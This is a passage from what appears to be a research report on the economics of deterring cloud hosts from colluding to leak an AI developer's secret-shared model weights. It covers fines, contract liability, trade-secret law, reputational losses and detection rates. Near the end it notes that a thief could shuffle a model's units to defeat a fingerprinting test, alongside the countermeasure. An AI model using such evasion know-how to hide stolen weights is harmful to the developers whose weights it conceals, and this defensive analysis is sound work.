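prize ÷ K > p × F + D.

If a leak has a 15% chance of being exposed, a loss of $13.5 billion that is certain to follow the leak deters as much as an extra $90 billion sanction that applies only on exposure. So a modest stake can matter more than a very large reputational loss that the host will probably escape.

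A large contract can have a similar effect. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate of $17 billion a quarter, so it can pay only if it keeps growing. If a rival used the stolen weights to undercut its prices, Anthropic might have to cancel or renegotiate its contracts, and the host that leaked the weights would lose income along with the other hosts.

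D depends on the buyer. A government that ran the model in secret for its own purposes might hardly reduce the developer's sales, so D could be close to zero. A competitor would do much more damage, but it might also pay more for the weights, so the prize could rise along with D.

Stakes protect the weights only if every group of hosts that could rebuild them includes at least one with a large stake. If any three of five hosts could rebuild the weights, the developer would have to give large stakes to at least three of the five.

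## Regulatory fines, lawsuits and contract liability

A cloud provider with no stake in the developer loses little from a leak unless someone exposes it. Courts and regulators could then add to the provider's losses. But breach fines have mostly been below 1% of a company's annual revenue, and they come from privacy laws that may not cover model weights. Trade-secret law is a much larger threat, because its maximum penalties grow with the value of the stolen secrets.

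### Maximum fines and actual fines

To illustrate a host's legal exposure, Shamis and colleagues point out that European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, and that the credit-records company Equifax settled for $575 million after its 2017 breach. Large companies have paid far less than 4% of revenue for breaches.

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, sets two ceilings on fines. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its revenue, whichever is higher, for violating the law's basic principles, such as by using personal data without a legal basis. For many other failures, including a cloud provider's poor security, the ceiling is €10 million or 2%.

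The GDPR also distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A cloud host is normally a processor and faces the 2% ceiling if hackers break in. But a processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller, so a host that sold a customer's personal data would risk the 4% ceiling.

Amazon's revenue was $638 billion in 2024, so its GDPR fines would be capped at about $12.8 billion for a less serious violation and $25.5 billion for a more serious one. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) puts the total of all GDPR fines reported from May 2018 to January 2026 at €7.1 billion ($8.4 billion). The higher cap is about three times that total.

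Even that total includes fines companies may never pay. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over its advertising. A court upheld the fine in March 2025, but CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Industry & Commerce* (2026) reports that another ruling set the fine aside a year later.

Equifax paid $575 million, or about 17% of its 2018 revenue, which is an unusually large share. Of that, $300 million went into a fund for the people affected, and the other $275 million, about 8% of revenue, went to the states and a federal regulator. The share was so large because Equifax was a fairly small company that had lost the records of about 147 million people, and even a few dollars per person was a lot relative to its revenue.

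The largest recent breach fine came from South Korea, which fined the online retailer Coupang 624.7 billion won ($409 million) in June 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Coupang hit with record $409 mil. fine over massive data breach*). Only about two-thirds of this was for the breach, and the other 201.1 billion won was for collecting records of users' online activity without permission and for other violations (IANS, 2026, *Coupang fined record $410 million over huge data breach, unauthorised data collection*). Coupang signaled that it would challenge the fine in court (Hürriyet Daily News, *S Korea hits Coupang with record fine over e-commerce data leak*). The previous Korean record was a 134.8 billion won fine on the phone company SK Telecom in August 2025.

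European breach fines have been smaller. GDPR Local's *Top 5 GDPR Fines in 2026* (2026) lists a combined €42 million fine on the French telecom companies Free and Free Mobile, which lost the records of 24 million subscribers. Infosecurity Magazine's *The 10 Biggest Data Breach Fines and Settlements of 2025* includes fines of €30 million for Vodafone's German business and £14 million for Capita, a British outsourcing company.

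The table compares these penalties with each company's annual revenue, or its parent's where the company belongs to a larger group.

| Company | Penalty for the breach | Annual revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax (2019) | $575 million, including compensation | $3.4 billion | 17% |
| Coupang (2026) | $277 million | $30.3 billion | 0.9% |
| SK Telecom (2025) | 134.8 billion won | 17.9 trillion won | 0.8% |
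| Capita (2025) | £14 million | £2.4 billion | 0.6% |
| Free and Free Mobile (2026) | €42 million | €10 billion | 0.4% |
| Vodafone Germany (2025) | €30 million | €37 billion | 0.1% |

At Coupang's rate, Amazon would pay about $5.8 billion. That may be too high for a hyperscaler. In 2024, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €251 million, about 0.2% of its revenue, for a breach that exposed about 29 million Facebook accounts. At that rate, Amazon would pay $1.3 billion. If colluding hosts had a 15% chance of exposure, each would face an expected fine of between $200 million and $900 million.

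British regulators have only recently begun to fine processors. Advanced Computer Software Group, which runs software for the National Health Service, was the first processor fined under Britain's version of the GDPR (Clifford Chance, *ICO fines processor after inadequate security measures lead to widespread disruption*, 2025). Hackers had entered through a customer account without multi-factor authentication and taken the personal information of 79,404 people, including instructions for getting into the homes of 890 who received care there.

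The British regulator first proposed a fine of £6.09 million, then reduced it to £3,076,320, partly because Advanced had worked with the authorities after the attack (ICO, *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack*, 2025). Advanced agreed not to appeal. The fine was about £39 per person affected. The British maximum for this kind of failure is £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so Advanced paid at most about 35% of the maximum.

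### Who pays when data leaks from a cloud

The Capital One breach is the best test so far of whether a large cloud provider pays when a customer's data leaks from its machines. In 2019 a hacker stole the personal information of about 98 million Americans that the bank Capital One stored on AWS. The hacker was a former AWS engineer, but broke in from outside through a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured.

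The bank regulator OCC (2020) fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud. Victims then sued both Capital One and Amazon. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) lists negligence and breach of contract among the claims against them. In 2020 the judge dismissed some claims but let others go ahead. Amazon then asked the judge to rule in its favor without a trial, but the parties settled before the judge decided.

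Capital One agreed to pay the whole $190 million, and in return the victims gave up their claims against both Capital One and Amazon, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital One Reaches $190 Million Settlement*. Capital One had already set the full amount aside, as American Banker's *Capital One settles class action cyber lawsuit for $190 million* reports, and both companies denied liability. Nothing in the judgment suggests that Amazon paid any of it. Amazon may have contributed privately, but the only visible consequence for it was more than two years of litigation.

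The fine and the settlement together came to about 0.9% of Capital One's annual revenue. One victim objected that the $190 million settlement was too small to punish the companies. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia replied that wanting to punish and deter was understandable but not a reason to reject a settlement. Settlements can therefore leave companies with too little reason to protect data, because judges consider whether they are fair to the victims, not whether they would deter other companies.

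Economic theory also suggests that it matters who bears the losses from a breach. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022) models firms whose clients can't see how much the firms spend on security. The firms spend too little because clients won't pay extra for protection they can't observe. Attackers respond by choosing attacks whose costs fall on the clients. If a regulator makes the firms pay for their clients' losses, the firms spend the efficient amount. This result is about carelessness, but a rule that left clients to bear the losses would also do less to deter a host from leaking on purpose.

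The Capital One breach is a poor guide to a deliberate leak, because Amazon could argue that its customer had made the mistake and that Amazon had gained nothing from the theft. Hosts that had pooled their shares could not make either argument.

### What cloud contracts allow a customer to claim

Cloud providers split security work with their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. AWS protects the buildings, machines and basic software, while the customer protects what it puts on them, for example by setting up firewalls and passwords correctly. Capital One was therefore responsible for its own firewall. A host that copied its share of a developer's weights, however, would be failing to meet its own security responsibilities.

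Even then, the standard contracts limit what the customer can recover. Under the AWS customer agreement, neither side can claim lost profits or "the value of your content", and total damages generally can't exceed what the customer paid for the affected service in the previous 12 months. A developer whose weights are worth far more than a year of those payments could recover almost none of its loss under these terms.

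Google Cloud's terms also cap damages at 12 months of fees, but the cap does not apply to "infringement of the other party's Intellectual Property Rights", which the terms define to include trade secrets. Microsoft's customer agreement does not cap liability for breaches of confidentiality unless they involve customer data, which would probably include weights stored on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft's cap does not apply to violations of intellectual property rights either, so a developer could probably still avoid it by suing over the theft of a trade secret.

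A court might also refuse to enforce a cap for deliberate harm. California's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a company can't use a contract to limit the damages it owes for willfully injuring someone. California law governs Google's standard terms, but Washington State law governs those of AWS and Microsoft. Few judges would sympathize with a host that invoked the cap after stealing from a customer.

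The largest AI developers negotiate their own contracts, worth tens of billions of dollars, rather than accept standard terms, and the liability clauses are mostly secret. If such a contract kept a cap of 12 months of fees, a developer that paid a host $10 billion a year could claim up to $10 billion. That could cover the full value of some models, although the same cap leaves a small customer with almost nothing.

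### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines is testing how well such a cap holds up in court with its lawsuit against CrowdStrike, a security software company. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Nobody stole any data, but Delta canceled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million.

CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company owed Delta less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). Their contract caps damages and excludes indirect losses. If the cap holds, Delta will recover less than 2% of the $500 million it says it lost.

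Delta can escape the cap by proving gross negligence or willful misconduct, according to TechTarget. Gross negligence is much worse than an ordinary mistake and involves ignoring a serious, obvious risk. Delta argues that CrowdStrike barely tested the update and sent it to every customer at once instead of in stages.

In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue much of its case against CrowdStrike, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The surviving claims include gross negligence and computer trespass. The trespass claim rests on Delta's allegation that it had opted out of automatic updates. In allowing the negligence claim, the judge noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong". But CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge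 was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments for recovering more than the contract allows.

The case was still far from a verdict almost two years after the outage. In its report for the quarter ending in April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) said the two sides were still gathering evidence. The company had offered other customers only small settlements, which its insurers would cover in full. Courts had dismissed its shareholders' suits, and a federal appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a suit by stranded passengers.

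CrowdStrike has so far paid very little for a worldwide outage that was plainly its own fault. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* puts the cost after insurance at $60 million for its 2025 financial year and $118 million for 2026. The following quarter added $18 million, bringing the total to about $196 million. CrowdStrike's revenue in that quarter was 26% higher than a year before.

Delta's hardest task is to show that CrowdStrike was reckless and not just careless. A developer suing over a deliberate leak could show this more easily, since hosts can't pool their shares by accident. But it would first have to prove that the hosts had pooled them, which would be difficult.

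### Trade-secret law and deliberate leaks

Privacy law would probably matter little in a case about leaked weights, because weights are usually not personal data. Models sometimes memorize personal details from their training data, though, and in 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A regulator could therefore try to fine a host under the GDPR, but it would first have to show that people could extract personal data from that model.

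Trade-secret law fits better. Under US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Secret weights clearly qualify, and splitting them among hosts is a strong protective step. A host that held its share lawfully could still be liable for leaking it, because the law also covers people who break a duty to keep something secret.

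A developer could sue in federal court for its actual losses plus any profit the thieves made that those losses don't already cover. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can add exemplary (punitive) damages of up to twice that amount, so the developer can recover at most three times its proven damages, plus legal fees.

Courts sometimes award the full amount. After the Chinese radio maker Hytera stole trade secrets from Motorola, a federal court awarded Motorola $135.8 million for the theft and twice that, $271.6 million, in exemplary damages. An appeals court upheld these damages in 2024, seven years after Motorola sued.

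Larger awards can be overturned on appeal. In 2022, a Virginia jury awarded the software company Appian more than $2 billion in a suit against its rival Pegasystems, but an appeals court reversed the verdict two years later.

Federal prosecutors could also charge the hosts with a crime. The maximum fine for an organization is $5 million or three times the value of the secret to that organization, whichever is higher. This value includes the research costs the organization avoided, so a host that used the weights itself could face a larger fine than one based on their sale price. Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years.

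Actual criminal fines have been much smaller. In 2018 US prosecutors charged the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC with helping to steal memory-chip designs from the American company Micron. They valued the designs at up to $8.75 billion and said the companies involved could be fined more than $20 billion. In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to a single lesser charge and paid $60 million, less than 1% of the $8.75 billion. UMC agreed to help prosecutors as part of the deal, so a colluding host might get a similar reduction for giving evidence against its partners.

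### Export controls and rules on weight security

If the buyer were foreign, the hosts might also violate export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

Broader controls still cover some sales. A company needs a license to send almost any unpublished American technology to a foreign military-intelligence agency or to a firm on the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist. The civil penalty for each violation can reach twice the value of the transaction. A criminal conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

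The government has again collected much less than the maximum. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei, a blacklisted Chinese company. The penalty was about 27% of the value of the sales, although the law allowed up to 200%.

Two newer laws directly address the security of weights, but they place the duties on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act requires developers to adequately secure the most powerful models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission can enforce this from August 2026 with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

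If a cloud provider leaked a developer's weights, the developer could thus, like Capital One, have to explain why it trusted that provider. These laws would apply to Google or Microsoft as developers of their own models, but they add almost nothing to the penalty for leaking a customer's weights.

### Liability for weights worth $5 billion

Suppose three hosts secretly rebuild a model's weights and sell them for $5 billion, and the developer later proves that it lost the same amount. The table shows what the hosts together might have to pay under US trade-secret law. The last column gives the chance of being caught and held liable at which the hosts would break even on average.

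| Outcome | Compensation | Exemplary damages | Criminal fines | Total | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $5 billion | None | None | $5 billion | 100% |
| Full exemplary damages | $5 billion | $10 billion | None | $15 billion | 33% |
| Legal maximum | $5 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion | 17% |

Compensation alone can't deter the hosts, since at worst they give back what they gained. Even the legal maximum of $30 billion falls slightly short if the chance of detection is 15%, as Shamis and colleagues assume. The expected penalty would then be $4.5 billion, against a gain of $5 billion. With full exemplary damages but no criminal fine, the expected penalty would be $2.25 billion.

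These percentages would be the same for a model worth $500 million or $50 billion, because every amount in the table is proportional to the model's value. This makes damages a better deterrent than a one-time fall in the host's stock price, but only until the damages exceed what the hosts can pay. Courts often hold each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss, so a hyperscaler that colluded with small hosts might have to pay their share too.

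The developer may also lose more than the buyer paid. If a rival used a $5 billion copy to take $20 billion of the developer's business, compensation and exemplary damages could reach $60 billion. The maximum criminal fine would still be $15 billion, because it depends on the value to the hosts. The break-even chance would then fall to about 7%. But the developer would have to prove that the rival's gains came from the stolen weights, which would be hard if the rival had good models of its own.

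Contract caps on liability could cut the developer's recovery from $15 billion to $1.5 billion, if it paid each of the three hosts $500 million a year and a court limited damages to 12 months of fees. A court is unlikely to enforce the caps after a deliberate theft, but a developer could rule this out by insisting on an exception for trade secrets in every host's contract.

The hosts' potential liability would be greater if the buyer were foreign and blacklisted. The civil export penalty on a $5 billion sale could reach $10 billion, although at the rate Seagate paid it would be about $1.4 billion.

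As with other costs, these penalties add to the fall in a host's market value only if investors had not expected them.

### When the leak benefits the host's own government

All of these penalties depend on a government willing to enforce them. If American hosts gave an American developer's weights to a US agency, the Justice Department would have to prosecute companies for helping its own government. US trade-secret law exempts otherwise lawful activity by government agencies, and its harsher offense of economic espionage applies only when the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. Export controls would generally not apply if the weights stayed in the country and never reached a foreign person.

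The developer could still sue the hosts, but the government might block the case by claiming that a trial would reveal state secrets. Congress could also give the hosts immunity afterward, as it did in 2008 for telephone companies that had helped with the government's warrantless surveillance program. A judge dismissed dozens of lawsuits against those companies the next year.

Any payment would more likely come from the government. In a 1984 case brought by the chemical company Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property and that the Constitution can require compensation when the government takes it. The developer could seek payment on this basis if it learned what had happened. The hosts would pay nothing, so the law would give them almost no reason to refuse.

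A foreign host that helped its own government would at least face hostile American authorities. The maximum fine for an organization that commits economic espionage is $10 million or three times the value of the secret to the organization, whichever is higher. But the United States can collect only from assets it can reach. It must also win a conviction, and in 2024 a US judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, the Chinese state-owned chipmaker that was the intended recipient of Micron's designs.

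Jinhua had already suffered heavily by then. The Commerce Department blacklisted it in October 2018, before any trial, and production stalled without American equipment. A foreign cloud provider that needed American AI chips would have similar reason to fear being blacklisted, which requires much less evidence than a conviction. The blacklist would not deter an American hyperscaler working with Washington. A developer worried about such cooperation could spread its shares among hosts in several countries, so that no single government has power over enough hosts to rebuild the weights.

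## Penalties for deliberate misconduct and the chance of being caught

Customers and investors can punish a company for cheating without waiting for a court. A company that cheats its own customers or investors tends to lose several times more from the damage to its reputation than from legal penalties. This reputational loss also tends to be larger than the average company's loss after a data breach. But colluding hosts would suffer it only if someone caught them, and pooling shares leaves much less evidence than most corporate crime.

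### Why a betrayal may cost more than a hack

Hackers break into careful companies as well as careless ones, so customers learn only a little from a hack about how careful a company is. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 out of 100 cloud providers are careless about security, and that each year hackers break into 10% of the careless providers and 5% of the careful ones. That makes two careless providers and four careful ones. A customer whose provider announces a break-in should raise its estimate of the chance that the provider is careless from 20% to 33%, so it is still more likely that the provider was careful but unlucky.

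A proven sale of a customer's secrets leaves no such doubt. If customers had thought that one provider in a hundred would sell their secrets, their estimate for this provider would rise from 1% to 100%. Better firewalls would not win them back, because the danger comes from the provider itself.

The provider could dismiss the people responsible and argue that everyone else is honest. That might work if a few engineers had acted alone. The argument would be hard to believe after a deal worth billions with a rival, because senior executives would probably have had to approve the deal.

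### Fraud against investors

The largest measured losses come from accounting fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 cases that US authorities brought against companies for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. They added up each stock's abnormal returns on the days when investors learned something new, from the first sign of trouble to the final settlement. On the first such day, the average stock fell 25%. Over all such days, the 384 companies with enough data lost an average of 38%.

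Part of that loss only corrects a false price. In an example from the paper, a company has $100 of assets on its books, and investors pay $1.50 for each dollar of assets, so the company is worth $150. Its managers invent another $10 of assets, and the price rises to $165. When the truth comes out, the price returns to $150. Karpoff and colleagues don't count this $15 drop as a loss of reputation, because it only removes the value investors had placed on the invented assets.

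The 384 companies lost $152.5 billion in total. Of this, $37.4 billion was the correction of false prices, and $13.6 billion was fines and shareholder lawsuits. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the other $101.5 billion, about 7.5 times the legal penalties, to lost reputation. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

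A company worth $1.8 trillion would lose $684 billion in a 38% fall, but that isn't a realistic estimate for a host. Most companies in the sample were far smaller, and the median loss was only $21.5 million. About a third of all the companies filed for bankruptcy. The victims were the investors who set the stock price, and after an accounting fraud they can't trust any figure the company has published. A host that sold weights would not necessarily have lied to its shareholders. The reputational figure is also what remains after subtracting the other costs, so it includes items such as managers' time and more expensive borrowing.

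US law requires listed companies to keep books that accurately reflect their payments, and 564 of the 585 cases involved charges under that rule. If colluding hosts disguised their payment in the accounts, exposing the leak would also reveal the false accounts, and investors might react as they do to fraud.

### Misconduct by British financial companies

American fraud cases unfold over years, and rumors move the stock price between announcements. British regulators used to keep an investigation secret until they had finished it and set the penalty, so investors usually learned everything at once. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used this practice to get a cleaner measurement. They began with 341 announcements from 2001 to early 2011 and kept the 83 about listed companies. They then dropped cases in which the news had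 leaked, the amount of compensation was unknown or other events could have moved the stock, which left 40.

In 26 of these cases, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable investments. These companies' stocks fell by an average of 2.62% over three days. Fines and compensation came to 0.31% of company value, which leaves a reputational loss of 2.31%. In the other 14 cases, the company had harmed outsiders, for example through weak checks against money laundering. Those stocks rose by an average of 0.24%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

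Fourteen cases are too few to prove that harming outsiders costs nothing. The t-statistic of 0.22 implies a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so an average loss of nearly 2% is compatible with the data. But the difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

One of the 26 cases resembles a small weight leak because a company used a business client's confidential information against that client. The client gave Morgan Grenfell, part of Deutsche Bank, some details of a large set of trades so that it could quote a price for carrying them out. Morgan Grenfell traded seven of the stocks for its own profit before it had won the work, and the client ended up paying more. The regulator fined Morgan Grenfell £190,000.

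A 2.62% fall in value would cost a host worth $1.8 trillion about $47 billion. That is about three times the $15 billion implied by the average in Kamiya and colleagues' study of personal-data thefts, which supports the idea that a host would lose more from deliberate misconduct than from being hacked.

Hyperscalers might lose a smaller percentage, however. Armour and colleagues found that the reputational loss was about 0.4 percentage points smaller for each 2.7-fold increase in company size. The median company was worth about £19 billion, and a $3 trillion hyperscaler is roughly 100 times as large. At that rate, its loss would be 1.8 points smaller, which would eliminate most of the 2.31%. This extrapolation is shaky, because the largest company in the sample was worth £108 billion and the size effect disappeared when they dropped an outlier. But Benaroch's study of service providers also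 suggests that large companies lose less, since large providers' stocks showed no clear fall.

### Harm to outsiders

Polluters mostly harm people who don't buy from them. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss was reputational. A summary of the same title by the investment manager Mirova says the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Stocks fell by 1.69% over two days when newspapers first reported an allegation and by 1.58% when they reported formal charges. The reputational part was about a fifth of the loss and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

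Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. In newer data, they found smaller falls in stock prices and again no significant reputational penalty.

| Misconduct | Who suffered | Cases | Average fall in stock price | Reputational part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accounting fraud | Investors | 384 | 38% | About two-thirds |
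| British financial misconduct | Customers or investors | 26 | 2.62% | 2.31 points |
| British financial misconduct | Outsiders | 14 | None | None |
| US environmental violations | Mostly outsiders | 478 | 1.69% after an allegation | Not distinguishable from zero |

These results make sense if customers and investors react mainly to what a company might do to them. Someone whose bank has cheated other clients has a reason to leave, while someone who rents servers from a polluter has no reason to expect worse service.

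The size of the effect is less certain. Armour and colleagues mention a larger study of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses, perhaps because it included many mild cases.

### Whom a weight leak harms

The developer is the host's customer, so a leak would be like the cases in which companies lost the most. But most of the loss depends on whether the host's other customers leave. A retailer's sales records are worth little to anyone else, and the retailer could reasonably conclude that no cloud provider would risk its business to sell them. A drug company, a chip designer or another AI developer has secrets worth stealing and would have more reason to leave.

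If a host helped its own government, foreign governments and companies would worry. Even if domestic customers stayed, the host could lose a large share of its customers.

The wider danger is to outsiders. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that thieves could train away a stolen model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. The evidence on pollution and money laundering suggests that a host's reputation would suffer little from such harm unless its customers were also at risk. Its expected losses could therefore be far smaller than the damage it caused.

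In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues argue that regulators should set much higher penalties for misconduct that harms outsiders, because markets don't punish it. The same argument applies to weight leaks, because trade-secret damages compensate the developer for its own losses and leave out the harm to everyone else.

### Certificate authorities

Few companies depend on trust as completely as certificate authorities. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate in which one of these companies vouches for the site's identity. Someone with a false certificate can impersonate the site and read what its visitors send. Browser makers keep lists of the authorities they trust, and their browsers warn users about certificates from any other authority.

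The Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar discovered on July 19, 2011, that hackers had broken in. They had obtained 531 false certificates (ITPro, *DigiNotar goes bankrupt after hack*). DigiNotar told the public nothing until late August, when Iranian users noticed false certificates on their Gmail connections (TechSpot, *DigiNotar declares bankruptcy after major security breach*). Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and others then revoked DigiNotar's certificates (Hofman, 2011, *The impact of Diginotar on Certificate Authorities and trust*). On September 20, about three weeks after the news came out, a Dutch court declared the company bankrupt and appointed a trustee to liquidate it (*Hacked Dutch Internet company declared bankrupt*, 2011).

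DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, suffered far less than DigiNotar did. It had expected DigiNotar to bring in about 2% of its 2011 revenue, according to Softpedia's *DigiNotar technology will be integrated in some of the new products*. A hyperscaler that lost all its business hosting split weights might be in a similar position, provided its other customers stayed.

Symantec was a much larger authority. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), it had let several other organizations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time that their security was deficient. Google removed Symantec's old certificates from its Chrome browser in stages during 2018. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the decision as a consensus among browser makers. Instead of rebuilding its certificate business, Symantec sold it to a competitor, DigiCert,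 for about $950 million in cash and a stake of roughly 30% in DigiCert, so the customer relationships were still worth a great deal to an owner that browsers trusted.

Chrome stopped trusting new Entrust certificates in November 2024, after years of smaller failures by the company. Entrust had been in trouble with Mozilla and other browser makers since 2020 (Ristić, 2024, *Entrust in Trouble*). The Chrome team cited six years of rule violations and broken promises to improve (Google, 2024, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Entrust's Todd Wilkinson called the decision disappointing but accepted that the company had to improve (Wilkinson, 2024, *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*). In January 2025, Entrust agreed to sell its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

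All three companies lost the business, though none had deliberately betrayed its customers. This suggests that a company can lose almost everything it earns from being trusted even if it doesn't betray anyone.

But a cloud provider would be much harder to shut out. Certificates are quick and cheap to replace, and a handful of browser makers could force even loyal customers to leave an authority by releasing a software update that made its certificates useless. No one has that power over the cloud industry. The nearest equivalent may be FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, but losing its approval would not force private customers to move.

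### How often companies get caught

Shamis and colleagues took their 15% detection probability from research on cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. In *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) studied 184 price-fixing cases that US authorities brought between 1961 and 1988. They estimated from the cartels' durations that a cartel's chance of getting caught was at most 13% to 17% a year.

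The figure is an upper limit because the sample contains only cartels that authorities caught. If authorities catch 5% of all cartels each year and another 10% break up on their own, about 15% end each year and the average cartel lasts about 6.7 years. The cartels that authorities catch also last about 6.7 years on average, because break-ups leave fewer old cartels to catch. A researcher who saw only the caught cartels would calculate from their lifespans that authorities catch 15% a year, three times the true rate.

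Shamis and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, but suggest that breaking into sealed processors could leave physical traces and raise the chance of detection. That doesn't help with secret sharing, because a host lawfully holds its own share and has no sealed processor to break into.

They also use a yearly detection rate as the chance that the plot is ever detected. If a leak had a 15% chance of being exposed each year, the chance of exposure within five years would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. At 5% a year, it would be 23%. So 15% could be too low for the whole plot if people keep using the leaked weights openly.

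For a leak that stays hidden, 15% is more likely to be too high than too low. Cartel members have to keep coordinating their prices, and their customers, who are overcharged every month, may complain. Hosts need to exchange their shares only once. Cartels today also face a greater risk that a member will confess than they did in Bryant and Eckard's period, because since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity to the first member that confesses before an investigation begins. That promise covers crimes such as price fixing, but not the theft of trade secrets.

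### Fraud and hacks that stay hidden

Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes unnoticed. Andersen collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron, and its other clients had to find new auditors. Investors, journalists and regulators also examined those companies closely.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two in 100 companies normally get caught committing fraud, but six in 100 of Andersen's former clients did during this period. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, the normal chance of detection would be two in six, or a third. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the normal chance would be lower. Dyck and colleagues estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light.

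Karpoff and colleagues give a more optimistic estimate. The number of enforcement cases in their sample was 40% of the number of companies that corrected their published accounts. If half of those companies were correcting honest mistakes, authorities would have pursued about 80% of the rest. But a fraud that nobody notices leads to no correction, so Dyck and colleagues' figure is a better guide to hidden crimes.

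Neither figure applies directly to a leak. Accounting fraud leaves false numbers in public documents that auditors check every year, but nobody audits whether a cloud provider has secretly shown a file to a competitor.

Companies also hide hacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) examined 276 cyberattacks on 156 US public companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack itself. In 47, an outsider revealed the attack after the company had known about it for at least two days and said nothing. The companies described the other 86 as immaterial.

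| | Company disclosed the attack | Outsider revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average stock fall in the first few days | 0.33% | 1.47% |
| Average stock fall over a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |
| Company's own estimate of damage, as a share of its value | 0.62% | 1.81% |

The damage estimates cover only 32 cases, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Companies also seem to have hidden the worse attacks, so anger at the concealment doesn't fully explain the larger fall for those attacks.

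Amir and colleagues used these falls to calculate when managers disclose attacks. If managers disclose an attack, the stock falls by the damage. If they stay silent, investors still lower the price a little, by the chance that the company is hiding an attack multiplied by the average damage of a hidden attack. Disclosed attacks lowered the price by an average of 0.72%. If their losses were spread evenly from zero to some cutoff, the cutoff would be twice that, or 1.44%. Hidden attacks lowered the price by an average of 3.56%, so managers would be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when investors put the chance of an attack at 1.44 ÷ 3.56, or 40%. They disclose only when investors already think the chance is at least that high.

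A colluding host would have even less reason to come forward, because it would be confessing to a crime. Someone inside or outside the company would have to expose it, and the drop in its stock might then be closer to those in the right-hand column.

### Public use of a stolen model

A provider would be most likely to get caught if it offered the stolen model to the public. Before a leak, a developer can train its model to give an unusual response to a secret phrase. It can then test any suspicious service by typing in the phrase, as Banerjee suggests. A thief who doesn't know the phrase would struggle to find and remove the response.

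In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu online, and people who tried it soon noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a file.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that need no advance preparation. Training starts from random numbers, so if two models were trained separately, unit 57 in one should match unit 57 in the other no better than it matches any other unit. The tests measure how closely the two models match, then shuffle one model's units many times and measure again. Unrelated models have a one in 1,000 chance of matching better in their original order than in all of 999 shuffled versions. The tests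 identified every related pair among 210 pairs of public models.

A thief could shuffle the units to defeat this test, so Zhu and colleagues designed another that first matches the units of the two models. Both tests require the suspect model's weights, which a thief would not hand over without a court order.

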